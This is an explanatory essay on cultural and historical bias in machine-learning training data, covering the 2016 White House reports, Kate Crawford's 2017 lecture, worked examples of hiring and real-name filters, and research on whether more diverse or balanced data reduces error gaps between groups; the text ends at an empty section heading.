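# Cultural and Historical Bias in Training Data, and Whether More Diverse Data Can Remove It

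## Bias, categories and diverse data: the argument of 2016 and 2017

Bias in machine learning is the tendency of a system that learns from examples to treat some groups of people worse than others or describe them in demeaning ways. People choose and sort the examples, and often take them from records of earlier decisions about loans, jobs or arrests. A system that learns from such records can repeat a culture's habits and an institution's past conduct in decisions about people who had no part in either. A common remedy is to use diverse data, which cover more groups, places, languages, sources or annotators (the people who label the examples). Two United States government reports from 2016 and a 2017 lecture by the researcher Kate Crawford framed much of the argument over whether that remedy works.

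### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that sorts people, things or text into categories that its designers fixed in advance, such as "spam" and "not spam", or "interview" and "reject". The designers assemble training data, the examples from which the system learns to sort, instead of writing out the rules themselves. Each example has a label, the answer that the system learns to reproduce. Sometimes an annotator supplies the label, for example by looking at a photograph and typing "cat". Sometimes the label comes from records that an institution kept for its own purposes, such as a company's records of which applicants it hired.

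During training, the program turns each example into numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, and computes a guess. A training procedure compares the guess with the example's label and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the guess less wrong. After many passes through the collection, the weights settle where the average error is about as small as the procedure can make it, and the program then applies them to new cases. Because the procedure never checks whether a label is right, a mistaken or unjust label changes the weights in the same way as a correct one.

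Because the procedure lowers the average error, it can leave a small group with a high error rate. Suppose one group supplies 95 percent of the examples and another supplies 5 percent, and the classifier errs on 2 percent of the large group and 20 percent of the small one. Its overall error is only 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20, or 2.9 percent, but the difference between the two groups' error rates, called the error gap, is 18 percentage points.

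A designer who wants to narrow the gap can change the mix of examples. Representative data contain groups in the same proportions as the population, so a group with 5 percent of the population supplies 500 examples out of 10,000. Balanced data contain equal numbers from each group, or 5,000 each if there are two. More examples of the small group will usually lower its error, with diminishing returns. A simple formula for the curve is e(n) = f + c·n^(−a), where n is the number of examples from the group, c and a are positive constants that set how fast the error falls, and f is the error floor, the part of the group's error that remains however much more data of the same kind the designer adds. The floor might come from wrong labels or from photographs too dark to show the relevant detail.

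Designers often cannot get the label that matters. No database lists everyone who is ill or has committed a crime, so designers use a proxy label, something an institution did record, such as the cost of care or an arrest. A classifier can predict the proxy very well and still be wrong about illness or crime.

### Two meanings of "bias"

Statisticians use the word "bias" without moral judgment. An estimate is biased if its average over many samples differs from the true value. The bias is E[θ̂] − θ, where θ is the true value, θ̂ is the estimate and E is the average over samples. A city that measures traffic only through smartphones will misjudge the movements of people who do not own one, whether or not anyone meant them harm. In the social sense, bias means unfair treatment of a person or group.

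Crawford spent part of the 2017 lecture on confusion over the word "bias". According to the technology site Packt Hub, she traced its meaning from a slanting line in the fourteenth century to undue prejudice in the sixteenth and a systematic difference between sample and population in the twentieth. Machine-learning researchers also say that a model has high bias when it is too simple to fit its data. In law, bias means judgment based on preconception instead of an impartial look at the facts. A system can therefore be unbiased by the engineer's definition and still produce a result that a lawyer would call biased.

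A balanced data set is also statistically biased, because it deliberately over-represents the small group, yet it may serve that group more fairly. The instruction to "remove the bias" is therefore incomplete, since "bias" could have either meaning. An engineer who makes a sample match the population fixes a real problem, but if the population's records contain unfair treatment, the sample will reproduce it.

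### The two White House reports of 2016

The Executive Office of the President published *Big Data: A Report on Algorithmic Systems, Opportunity, and Civil Rights* in May 2016. US chief technology officer Megan Smith, data scientist DJ Patil and Domestic Policy Council director Cecilia Muñoz presented the report. They wrote that algorithmic systems depend on "the imperfect inputs, logic, probability, and people who design them", a line that the Electronic Privacy Information Center highlighted in *White House Report Points to Risks with Big Data* (2016). The report challenged the belief that a method must be objective because it runs on data, as the public-sector news site GovInsider noted in *US report warns on big data discrimination*.

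The report separates faults in an algorithm's inputs from faults in its design. The input faults include poor selection of data (recording car trips but not bicycle trips), data that are incomplete, incorrect or out of date, samples that favour some people (such as smartphone users), and the perpetuation of historical bias, as when an employer hires people who "fit the culture". The design faults include badly built matching systems, recommendation services that narrow a person's options, programs that mistake correlation for causation, algorithms that fail to compensate for lopsided data, and models too opaque for anyone to find the bias in them. *Algorithmic Bias*, a conference tutorial by Hajian, Bonchi and Castillo (2016), condensed both lists that summer.

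Collecting data more widely can fix most of the input faults. For example, a city can count bicycles, and a researcher can survey people who have no smartphone. Hiring for cultural fit is harder to fix this way because the problem is the hiring itself, and the employer's records of it may already be complete, accurate and current.

The case studies covered credit, employment, higher education and criminal justice. The table of contents, which Data Science Central reproduced, lists a problem, an opportunity and a challenge for each field. In credit, the problem was that many Americans had little or no credit history. Lenders could fill the gap with phone bills, educational background or social-media connections, but Nextgov's coverage, *White House* (2016), noted that those sources could also reinforce existing disparities. In employment, the report describes a start-up that looks for people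 who took an early interest in computing, a criterion that favours men even though it does not mention sex.

The report proposed modest remedies. It called for ways for people to correct their data and appeal against decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, *White House Releases Report on Big Data and Discrimination*. The White House post announcing the report, excerpted in Schneier on Security's *White House Report on Big Data Discrimination* (2016), described its aim as identifying issues and did not promise solutions. Mathbabe's blog post *White House report on big data and civil rights* (2016) praised the report but criticized it as too hypothetical, with too few examples of harm already under way.

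Five months later, a different body, the National Science and Technology Council, published the second document. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is a general survey of AI, covering topics from self-driving cars to weapons, and it cites the May report. It discusses bias in just over two pages, under the heading "Justice, Fairness, and Accountability". The Council warned there that incomplete or biased data in criminal justice can make existing bias worse, and that a model trained on biased past hiring decisions can perpetuate that bias when it screens applicants.

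The Council also disputed what it called a common misconception, that bias enters an algorithm "if and only if" its developers are biased. It wrote that developers with the best intentions can build a system with biased results because they may not understand the system well enough to foresee what it will do. It illustrated this with a thought experiment about a filter for false names that misjudges a small ethnic group, and with a real photo-captioning program that had attached the word "gorilla" to some close-up pictures of dark-skinned people. Tests had shown the program to be accurate on a high percentage of all photographs, but that average did not reveal a rare error whose meaning depended on a history the model did not represent.

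The Council emphasised changes to how developers work and who they are more than it emphasised additional data. It reported the view of Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, that developers should list the bad outcomes they can imagine and build a specialised test for each. It asked for ethical training together with the technical skill to act on it. It also called for a more diverse workforce, since women made up 18 percent of computer science graduates and 13.7 percent of participants at one of the largest AI conferences of 2015. A more varied team may notice failures that a uniform team would miss. Diversifying the team is a separate proposal from changing the training examples, although people often confuse the two.

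### The hiring example worked through

In the legal paper *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) had already described the mechanism behind the Council's hiring warning. They wrote that data mining can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers, so the "patterns" it finds may simply be existing patterns. In the Council's example, a search for candidates who resemble past hires will tend to find more people like those already on the team. Some invented numbers show why a larger dataset does not help.

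Suppose a firm's managers have hired 60 of every 100 well-qualified men who applied and 30 of every 100 equally well-qualified women. A model trained on these applications, each labelled "hired" or "rejected", will give a qualified man a score near 0.60 and a qualified woman a score near 0.30 if it fits the labels well. With 1,000 women in the data, the random error in the women's score would be about 1.4 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000)). With 100,000 women, it would be about 0.14 points. More data therefore brings the estimate closer to 30 percent, the rate at which these managers hired women, and does not move it towards 60.

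Balancing the number of men and women in the file changes little. If the firm discards men's applications until there are as many men as women, the hiring rate in the remaining records is still 60 percent for men and 30 percent for women. Deleting the column that records sex may not help much either, because other entries, such as the early interest in computing in the May report's example, partly indicate an applicant's sex.

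An ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the bias either. The firm would normally set aside some of its old records and check how often the model predicts the managers' decisions. Because the same managers made those decisions too, a model that has learned their preference for men scores better than one that has not. Its measured error could be small even though it gives qualified women half the chance it gives equally qualified men.

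Data from a different source can do more. Suppose the firm pools its records with those of a second employer of the same size, which hired 60 of every 100 qualified men and 50 of every 100 qualified women. The pooled rate for women is 40 percent, so the gap between men and women falls from 30 percentage points to 20. The second employer's records reduce the preference without removing it, and only because that employer favored men less. To remove the preference, the firm would need another kind of label, such as scores from assessors who judged the work without knowing who did it.

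The same problem occurs in medicine. In a public conversation in San Francisco in 2018, separate from the lecture, Crawford described a study of pneumonia patients by Rich Caruana and colleagues. *On Ingesting Kate Crawford’s “The Trouble with Bias”*, published by the software company Domino, recounts her description. A hospital had always sent one very high-risk group straight to intensive care. Its records therefore held no examples of such patients going without that care, and a model trained on the records recommended sending them home. The researchers caught the error because they had also built a version of the model whose workings they could read. More years of records from a hospital with the same policy would have lacked the same examples.

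### Data as evidence against discrimination

The May report described the benefits of big data as well as its risks. Smith, Patil and Muñoz wrote that big data, properly used, could be "a tool for overcoming long-standing bias", and Nextgov's *White House techies explore the intersection of big data and ethics* (2016) quoted those words near the top of its story. Joshua New made this the main point of *The White House Is Starting to Get It Right on Big Data* (2016), published by the Center for Data Innovation. He welcomed what he saw as a change of mind in the administration since its first big-data report, in 2014, which had referred to "encoding discrimination in automated decisions". He credited the change to Patil's arrival as chief data scientist in 2015 and to enthusiasm generated by several federal data projects, and he backed the call for more research into algorithms that serve social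 and economic ends. Civil-rights advocates liked the report for both its warnings and its hopes. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil and Human Rights Coalition Applauds Big Data and Civil Rights Report* (2016) quotes its promise of "snapshots of opportunities and dangers".

New's emphasis is sound, because a manager's prejudice is hard to prove from one rejection and much easier to see in ten thousand. Hajian and colleagues devoted a large part of their tutorial to this use of data, which they call discrimination discovery. If p₁ is the share of a protected group that is refused and p₂ is the share of everyone else that is refused, the risk difference is p₁ − p₂ and the risk ratio is p₁/p₂. The invented firm refused 70 percent of qualified women and 40 percent of qualified men, so the risk difference is 30 points and the risk ratio is 1.75. The tutorial adds that American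 courts look at selection rates instead, and the women's rate here is half the men's. An auditor needs the applicants' sex and some fair measure of their qualifications to make the comparison, so a firm that deletes this information for the sake of neutrality also deletes the evidence of any discrimination.

Data can also reach people whom older methods pass over. A borrower with no credit history but ten years of punctual rent payments is a better risk than a lender would assume from an empty file, and a lender who adds the rent records can see that. So the optimists and the pessimists of 2016 were largely talking about different uses of a record. A company's hiring file is poor training data for a screening model but excellent evidence in an audit of its managers, although the audit cannot supply the decisions that fair managers would have made.

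### Crawford's lecture: harms, and the categories themselves

In December 2017, Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft and New York University, gave a keynote, "The Trouble with Bias," at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now known as NeurIPS. According to Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience*, nearly 8,000 researchers came to the conference in Long Beach, California, and her talk contained no equations. In the abstract, NeurIPS's *The Trouble with Bias*, she wrote that bias could come from the training data, the model, the goals of the system, or the system working less well for some populations.

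The lecture's best-known contribution is a distinction between two kinds of harm, which Crawford had developed that year in a paper with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource from a group, such as a mortgage or a job. It happens at a definite moment, and an auditor can count it. A representational harm occurs when a system depicts or classifies a group in a way that demeans or erases it. This kind works slowly, through attitudes and beliefs, and is harder to measure. Packt Hub lists five forms that Crawford gave:

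- stereotyping, as when a translation program turns a gender-neutral Turkish pronoun into "he" or "she" according to the occupation in the sentence;
- failure of recognition, as when camera software took Asian faces to be blinking;
- denigration, through offensive labels or search suggestions;
- under-representation, as in an image search for "CEO" that returned almost only men;
- ex-nomination, in which the dominant group goes unnamed because everyone treats it as the norm.

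Most research up to then had dealt with allocative harm. Crawford argued that representational harm underlies allocative harm, and that technical fixes, though necessary, would not address all of it.

Hajian and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson, which found that women made up 11 percent of image search results for "CEO" at a time when 27 percent of American chief executives were women. Google later made its results more balanced, as Gizmodo recalled in its coverage of the lecture. Representative results would show 27 percent women and tell schoolchildren who run the search that the job mostly belongs to men, while showing 50 percent would misstate who runs companies. Statistics can measure how far the results are from either target, but people have to choose the target. When Crawford asked "what are you resetting to?" in the 2018 conversation,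 she was restating her objection that "scrubbing to neutral", the practice of editing out unwanted associations, requires somebody to decide what counts as neutral.

Crawford then turned from the examples to the categories. She told the audience that a seventeenth-century thinker had counted eleven genders, including men, women, gods, goddesses and inanimate objects. Facebook had offered its users two genders four years before the lecture and fifty-six by 2017. The old list sounds comic now, and her point was that today's lists will date as well. According to Domino's transcript, she said that classification "is always a reflection of culture", and so is always slightly arbitrary and of its time.

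Collecting more diverse data does not by itself change the categories a classifier uses. Suppose a classifier sorts portraits into two gender categories. Its designers can gather photographs and hire annotators from every country, but each annotator will still have to put every face into one of those two categories. The classifier's accuracy may become much more even across countries, though it will still have only two possible answers. No accuracy figure will show this limitation, because the test labels use the same two categories.

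Crawford drew here on an older study of classification, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999). Bowker and Star defined a classification system as a set of boxes, literal or metaphorical, into which people put things to do bureaucratic or scientific work. Using cases such as the international list of diseases and racial classification under apartheid, they showed how categories that somebody once chose become standards that later users no longer notice, with serious consequences for people who do not fit them.

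Crawford closed the lecture with three recommendations. The first was "fairness forensics", which meant testing how a system works across different populations before release and keeping records throughout a training set's life of who built it and which groups it over-represents. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a widely used set of photographs, was 77.5 percent male and 83.5 percent white, and its users would have learned this from such a record. Second, she asked engineers to work with specialists from outside computing, particularly on systems that make high-stakes decisions. Third, she asked them to think harder about the ethics of classification by finding out who wants people sorted into groups, and why. Her example was René Carmille, who saved people from the death camps during the Second World War by sabotaging a census system that better data would have made more dangerous.

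### Whether the problem can be solved

Almost three months after the lecture, Crawford said on a Microsoft Research podcast (2018) that there is "no quick technical fix to bias". The remark leaves open whether a slower technical fix is possible, and the philosopher Brown (2025), in *Ethics and AI Classification*, argues that she has never settled that question. He examines the fourth chapter of her later book *Atlas of AI* (2021). The chapter's main example is the image collection ImageNet, and he finds five lines of argument in it that lead to different conclusions.

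Three of the five arguments allow for at least a partial solution. One is that designers can fix bad categories if they invest enough money and expertise and revise the categories regularly. Another is that the distortions lie in language, wealth and institutions, so fair categories would have to wait for social change. The third is that sorting objects is acceptable but sorting people in the same way is not, which suggests asking for people's consent or leaving them out. The remaining two arguments allow for no solution. One is that every division of people into kinds is an exercise of power, so a list of fifty-six genders exercises power just as a list of two does. The other is that turning a thing into data always strips away its context and reduces its qualities to quantities, so a bigger collection only repeats the loss on a larger scale. Brown considers the objection that the distortions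 persist only because nobody has gathered enough data yet, and replies on behalf of this last argument that the conversion into data is itself the cause.

Brown concludes that Crawford leans towards the argument from power but does not hold to it. She grants that ImageNet's later revisions made it somewhat fairer, and she asks who should get to choose the categories, which would matter little if every choice were equally bad. Brown's criticism is fair to the book. It has less force against the lecture, whose recommendations assume that systems can improve. A trial across different populations, for example, is useful only if a poor result can lead to a better system. Even if no set of categories can be neutral, some do far less damage than others, and an engineer can act on that without first settling the philosophical question.

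The more useful part of Brown's article for the question of diverse data may be a distinction he takes from the media theorist Matteo Pasquinelli. World bias is the unequal treatment that exists in society before any machine is involved. Data bias enters when people capture, format and label the examples, and algorithmic bias enters when the program compresses and approximates the data. Wider collection acts on data bias. It affects world bias only if the new examples come from people or institutions that behaved differently, as the second employer did, and it doesn't change the list of categories unless somebody also rewrites it. How much of a system's bias is of each kind is a matter of fact that differs from case to case, so wherever builders have widened their data, evidence can show what the more diverse data changed and what they left unchanged.

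## Real-name checks: how a small group is misjudged

The false-name filter that the National Science and Technology Council described in October 2016 came from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's *How big data is unfair* (2014). In Hardt's example, a social network tries to sort user names into "real" and "fake". White American men often share names, so among them a unique name is a fairly good sign of a fake profile. In some ethnic groups names vary far more, and many real people have names that few or no others share. A filter that learned its rule from the whole population will flag those people, even if every group appears in the training data in its correct proportion.

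Hardt gave two reasons for the failure. First, there is always proportionately less data about a minority, so predictions about its members tend to be worse. Second, a pattern that holds in the majority may be absent or even reversed in the minority. More data should help with the shortage, but it is less clear whether it helps when customs differ. An invented population shows how large each effect can be.

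### Counting names

Suppose a network has 100,000 users, of whom 98,000 belong to a majority and 2,000 to a minority, the same proportions as in the population. All use their real names. Each group draws its names evenly from its own list of 1,000, and no name is on both lists. The filter flags a person if nobody else in the sample has the same name.

In a group of n people, each of the other n − 1 members has a 999 in 1,000 chance of having a different name from a given member, so the chance that the filter flags that member is 0.999^(n−1). For a member of the majority, this is 0.999^97,999, a decimal point followed by more than forty zeros. For a member of the minority, it is 0.999^1,999, or about 13.5 percent, so the filter flags about 270 of the 2,000. Both groups choose names in the same way, and the minority does worse only because it is small. More data can fix this completely. With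 10,000 minority members in the sample, the filter would flag fewer than one of them on average.

Suppose 20 percent of the minority have names that their parents coined for them alone, while the rest still draw from the list. Among 2,000 members, the filter flags all 400 people with coined names and about 20 percent of the other 1,600 (0.999^1,599), for a total of about 36 percent.

| Minority members in the sample | Share the filter flags if all names come from the list | Share it flags if 20 percent have coined names |
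|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.5% | 36.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 21.5% |
| 20,000 | almost 0% | 20% |
| 200,000 | almost 0% | 20% |

With 20,000 members, every name on the list has several bearers, and the filter no longer wrongly flags any of them. It still flags everyone with a coined name, however large the sample becomes, so a balanced file with 50,000 people from each group would give the same 20 percent error rate. This error floor exists because a unique name is ordinary in this group's naming culture but suspicious in the other.

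The problem is again hard to see in the overall error rate, because even in the worst row of the table, the filter wrongly flags only about 0.7 percent of the network's 100,000 users. Hardt knew of no principled way to distinguish an error concentrated in one group from ordinary unpredictability.

### Native American names on Facebook

In February 2015, Facebook locked out Dana Lone Hill, a Lakota woman who had used the site since 2007, because it believed her name was false. Bogado (2015) reported in *Native Americans Say Facebook Is Accusing Them of Using Fake Names* that she sent the company a photo ID, a library card and a piece of mail. She got back in briefly the next day before Facebook shut her out again. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, the lockout lasted nearly a week and ended only after several news articles. Facebook had deactivated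 Parmelee Kills The Enemy's account in 2009, and it later took down Shane Creepingbear's on Indigenous Peoples' Day.

The evidence suggests that these flags came from user reports rather than a filter like Hardt's. Infosecurity Magazine's *Facebook Faces Class-Action from Native Americans Over Name Policy* described the flags as "presumably automated", but this was a guess. EFF wrote that Facebook did not police names itself and relied on reports from other users. Engadget's *Native Americans still battling Facebook over 'real name' policy* (2015) reported that these often came in bunches from users targeting minorities. None of these accounts shows that a learned model made the decision.

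Some of the people who reported names may have applied much the same rule as the filter, judging a name false because it was unlike the names they knew. Knowing more Native American names might have corrected them, but it would not stop a user from deliberately reporting a rival or an enemy. EFF noted that government supporters in Vietnam had organised reporting sprees against political activists. It proposed procedural changes: a daily limit on reports from any one account, a review of accounts that complain often, a clear appeals process, and continued access for users while Facebook looked into a report.

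Complaints from drag queens in 2014 had already led Facebook to ask for an "authentic" name, the one a person uses in everyday life, instead of insisting on a legal one. The new wording did not protect Lone Hill, because the company still acted on reports in the same way. A later Vice article, *Facebook Is Still Making It Difficult for Native Americans*, found that people who had publicised their cases had their accounts back, but it found no sign of a general change.

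Asking for documents is a better test than rarity, because a driving licence shows whether a name is really this person's, however rare it is. In principle, it could clear everybody with a coined name, but the burden of proof would fall almost entirely on one group. In the invented network with a large sample, a fifth of the minority would have to send documents, and practically nobody in the majority would. Lone Hill said that the company went on to ask for credit cards and Social Security numbers, which she was not comfortable sending.

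### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offered a more general way to work out which errors additional data can cure. They imagine training the same kind of program many times, each time on a different random sample of the same size. The program's typical prediction for a person is the one that most of these versions give. A group's average error then has three parts:

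- Noise (N) is the error that even the best possible prediction would make from the information on record. Only further information about each person can lower it.
- Bias (B) is the error that arises because the typical prediction differs from the best possible one. This is the engineer's sense of the word, and the remedy is a more flexible model.
- Variance (V) is the error that arises because individual versions differ from the typical one, depending on which examples they happened to receive. More examples reduce it.

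The error gap between two groups, labeled 0 and 1, is |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|. For yes-or-no predictions, the averages use weights that can be negative, because random variation sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.

Once a few impostors join the network, the name filter's error includes bias, variance and noise. Suppose the minority has 20,000 real members, 4,000 of them with coined names that occur only once, and there are also 200 false accounts with unique invented names. The filter flags all 4,200 unique names and is wrong about 4,000 of the 20,200 accounts, or 19.8 percent. If it accepted unique names from this group, it would be wrong only about the 200 impostors, or 1 percent. Nearly 19 points of the error are therefore bias, which arises because the filter applies the same rule to unique names in both groups. The remaining 1 percent is noise as long as the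 filter uses only a person's group and how often the name occurs. The extra 16 points seen earlier with only 2,000 members were variance, because a different sample would have left different people without a namesake.

Hardt explained why it is hard to use a separate rule for each group. The system would have to ask people about their group membership and act on the answer, which many people find objectionable in itself. Groups also overlap and have unclear boundaries. Computationally efficient methods exist for learning one simple dividing line, but not for learning an arbitrary combination of two. When Chen and colleagues tried separate classifiers in preliminary tests, the error rose for both groups, because each classifier had fewer examples and could not learn from the other group's.

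The researchers' main experiments show that similar-looking gaps can have different causes. One experiment used census records of 32,561 Americans to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 44.8 percent of the women who did and 38.8 percent of the men. When the researchers increased the training data from 1,000 people to 10,000, this gap shrank by 40 percent, and the fitted curves suggest that about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data from the same source. The model also wrongly placed 11.1 percent of lower-earning men and 3.3 percent of lower-earning women above $50,000. The curves suggest that this gap would stay at about 8 points even with unlimited data.

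To find out what was missing, Chen and colleagues looked for clusters of people in which the model's error rates differed greatly between men and women. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2 percent of high-earning women but only 15.7 percent of high-earning men. They suggested that the recorded data explain male managers' salaries better than female managers' salaries. If so, more detailed job categories could help, but another 10,000 records of the same kind would not. By contrast, when they predicted book ratings from the text of reviews, errors were larger for female authors than for male authors, and their projections suggested that sampling more authors of the less represented sex could close the gap entirely.

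A small group can also have the lowest error. In a test on the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients, the model predicted deaths most accurately for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4 percent of the total, while White patients made up 70.8 percent. Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates, 10.3 and 10.9 percent, yet the model's error rates for them were very different. All of this analysis assumes that the labels are correct, which they are not when, for instance, the cost of care is used as a measure of illness.

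### Group size and the error floor

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, put the effect of group size into a formula for the error of a group g:

error_g ≈ σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the number from all groups. The constant σ_g measures how much the group's error depends on the number of its own examples, and τ_g measures how much it depends on the total number. The positive exponents p and q set how fast each part shrinks as examples are added, and δ_g is the error floor. The formula extends the simpler curve e(n) = f + c·n^(−a) by letting one group benefit from another's data.

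More examples from the group reduce both of the shrinking parts, while examples from other people reduce only the part with τ_g. Neither kind moves δ_g, which needs better labels, further information about each person or a different sort of model. In the name filter, τ_g is zero because majority names tell the filter nothing about minority ones, and δ_g is 0.20. (The rest of the error there falls even faster than the formula allows, because it halves with every 700 or so additional people who draw from the list.)

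Most real tasks lie somewhere in between. For example, an extra year of schooling might add the same amount to salaries in two groups that have different starting levels. A model predicting salaries can then use everyone's records to estimate the value of schooling, but only a group's own records to estimate its starting level.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five data sets. For pictures of animals and vehicles, τ_g was practically zero, so adding vehicle pictures did almost nothing to reduce the program's error on animals. With the fitted values for animals (σ = 1.9, p = 0.47, δ = 0.001), the formula gives an error of about 20 percent for 500 animal pictures and about 7 percent for 5,000. For census incomes, online courses and book reviews, the total amount of data mattered more than the group's own share.

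One of their results shows that giving a minority more than its share of the examples can lower the average error, which goes against a common defence of lopsided data. If σ and p are the same for all groups, the average error is lowest when each group's share of the examples is proportional to γ_g^(1/(p+1)), where γ_g is the group's share of the population. With p = 1 this means taking square roots, so a 2 percent minority should supply √0.02 / (√0.02 + √0.98), or 12.5 percent, of the examples. This is because each extra example helps less the more a group already has. In a representative sample of 10,000, with 200 examples from the minority and 9,800 from the majority, adding one minority example lowers the average error 49 times as much as adding one majority example, even after allowing for how few people benefit. The best mix here lies between representative and balanced data, though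 it would be different if one group's σ were larger.

The formula's constants are hard to estimate in practice. Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to choose the mix for a larger collection, aiming to lower the error for the worse-off group. On average, their method beat both representative and balanced sampling. But across ten repetitions, the share it recommended for one genre in a collection of 40,000 ranged from almost zero to 82 percent. Adding data can also hurt accuracy, contrary to the formula's assumption. When they removed one study's 7,401 images, all benign, from a collection of 16,965 skin images, the model ranked the lesions from the remaining studies more accurately.

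An easier alternative is to keep the same data and count each minority example more heavily during training. Rolf and colleagues found that this helped most when a group made up a very small share of the data, but that it helped less than having a good mix in the first place. It can also make the result unstable, because a few people's peculiarities then strongly affect it. It would not help the name filter, because counting a woman 49 times does not add a second person with her name. Hardt doubted that better training methods could close a gap caused by a group's small numbers, since any method that got more out of few examples would also improve predictions about the majority.

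### Changing the mix of patients

To measure the effect of changing the mix of training data, researchers have to hold everything else constant. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues came close to this in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), using images from the ISIC archive, an international collection of skin photographs. After removing duplicates and repeated images of the same patient, they had 35,884 lesions, 7,074 of them malignant. They used linear programming, a method for finding the best solution under fixed constraints, to assemble training sets with exact proportions of men and women, age groups and diagnoses.

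To test the effect of sex, the researchers made seven mixes of training data, with 100, 95, 75, 50, 25, 5 and 0 percent male patients. Every training set had about 3,500 images, split evenly between malignant and benign lesions and between patients under and over 60. The test set had equal numbers of men and women. The researchers trained three versions of a standard image classifier on each mix, using five random splits, for a total of 105 runs. One version learned only to recognise malignant lesions, another also learned to predict the patient's sex, and a third was penalised for retaining information about sex. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one.

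The performance gap between the sexes largely followed the mix of men and women in the training images. All three versions did better on men when men supplied 75 percent or more of the images. The plain version did about equally well on both sexes with a balanced mix, and it did better on women only when the training images included no men. Somewhat surprisingly, it did about as well on men as on women when only 5 percent of the images showed men, but it did worse on women when only 5 percent showed women. The two special training methods did not reliably remove men's advantage when most of the images showed men.

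The results for age were different. The researchers divided patients into five brackets, from 50 and under to 81 and over, and made three mixes of images: a younger one (35, 30, 20, 10 and 5 percent, from youngest to oldest), a balanced one, and an older one that reversed the younger proportions. Accuracy was highest for the youngest bracket in all three, even when it supplied only 5 percent of the images, and generally declined with age. The balanced mix improved accuracy for patients in their seventies compared with the younger mix, but did not remove the overall decline. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that wrinkles, pigment changes and blood vessels in older skin hide the signs of cancer. In the terms of Chen and colleagues, that would be noise, and adding more images of older patients would not make any one image easier to read.

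There are reasons to treat the age result as provisional. The older mix had only 2,348 training images against 4,740 for the younger one, so the mixes differed in size as well as composition. Within the youngest bracket, malignant cases were concentrated near age 50 while benign ones also came from much younger people, which may have made that bracket easier to classify. The researchers also ran no significance tests. Finally, a slow improvement can be mistaken for a floor. When Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to images from the same archive, the exponent for patients aged 55 and over was about 0.2, with a floor near zero. At that rate, halving the error takes 2^(1/0.2), or 32, times as many images of older patients, and changing the mix within a file of 4,000 could not show such an improvement.

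The size of the training set may also explain why an earlier study by Katharina Sies and colleagues found no significant sex gap in a commercial skin-cancer classifier, which was trained on more than 150,000 images, mostly from male patients. Raumanns and colleagues suggest this explanation, and it matches what the formula predicts if the sex gap is mostly variance. Their own models did markedly worse on smartphone photographs from Brazil, regardless of how age or sex was balanced in the original archive.

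In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that the usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data. They trained partly trained models further on eleven mixes of the same size, in which a group's share ranged from 0 to 100 percent. On chest X-rays, a model was as accurate for old patients when this further training included none of them as when it included only them. On skin images, accuracy for one source of pictures fell by almost 10 percent when that source was left out. Some groups gained nothing from a larger share even though they had been scarce in the original training or the model had performed poorly on them.

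Alloula and colleagues propose that the answer depends on how the model represents the groups internally, as positions in a space of numbers. If members of two groups with the same diagnosis have nearly the same position, the model can learn about one group just as well from examples of the other, so the proportion of each in the training data hardly matters. If their positions are far apart, the model needs examples from both groups. The researchers proved this for models in which only the final layer changes, and found the expected correlation in four image and text datasets. Developers can measure the distance between groups before collecting more data, so the test could save them a good deal of money, but it does not show how to help a group that needs something other than more examples.

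### What balancing costs

The simplest way to balance data is to discard some of it. In the invented network, with all names on the lists, that would leave 2,000 people from each group and remove 96 percent of the file. The filter would then flag 13.5 percent of both groups, which would close the error gap without helping anyone in the minority. Discarding does less harm when many examples are redundant. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (Wilson, Millard and colleagues, 2026) points to methods that remove 25 to 30 percent of a standard set of 1.28 million ImageNet photographs without loss of accuracy, and argues that choosing carefully what to keep can also reduce bias.

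Collecting more data requires someone willing to pay for it. *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (Chaintreau, Maio and Ziani, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a market in which sellers decide how many examples of each group to produce, buyers pay for accurate predictions, and a marketplace sets prices and divides the income among sellers. Groups can differ in what their examples cost, how hard they are to predict and how much buyers will pay for accuracy. In the model, without intervention, sellers produce more data about the groups that bring in more profit.

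The paper uses illustrative prices of $0.001 for a word in a widely used language and $0.003 for a word in a rare one. At these prices, a seller with $1,000 can produce a million words in the common language, or 250,000 in each. Balancing the two languages therefore halves the total and cuts the common-language text to a quarter. If buyers want mainly the common language, they will pay less for the balanced data, and the seller will have less to spend on the next round.

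Chaintreau and colleagues show that in a small market, this feedback from a balance requirement can drive every seller out, leaving even the group it was meant to help with less data and lower accuracy than before. In a large and growing market, the cost of the requirement can shrink towards nothing as a share of what the participants earn, and some of them end up better off. The model assumes that data from one group does not improve accuracy for another, which probably overstates the cost. It also gives every accuracy curve a ceiling that buying more examples does not raise, the counterpart of the error floor.

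Collecting more data about a particular group can also harm its members. Rolf and colleagues warn that it can subject them to surveillance or bypass their consent. A small group may have no more members to add. A network that has already enrolled all 2,000 members cannot find another 96,000, but it can stop treating a unique name as evidence of fraud.

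## Household objects photographed around the world

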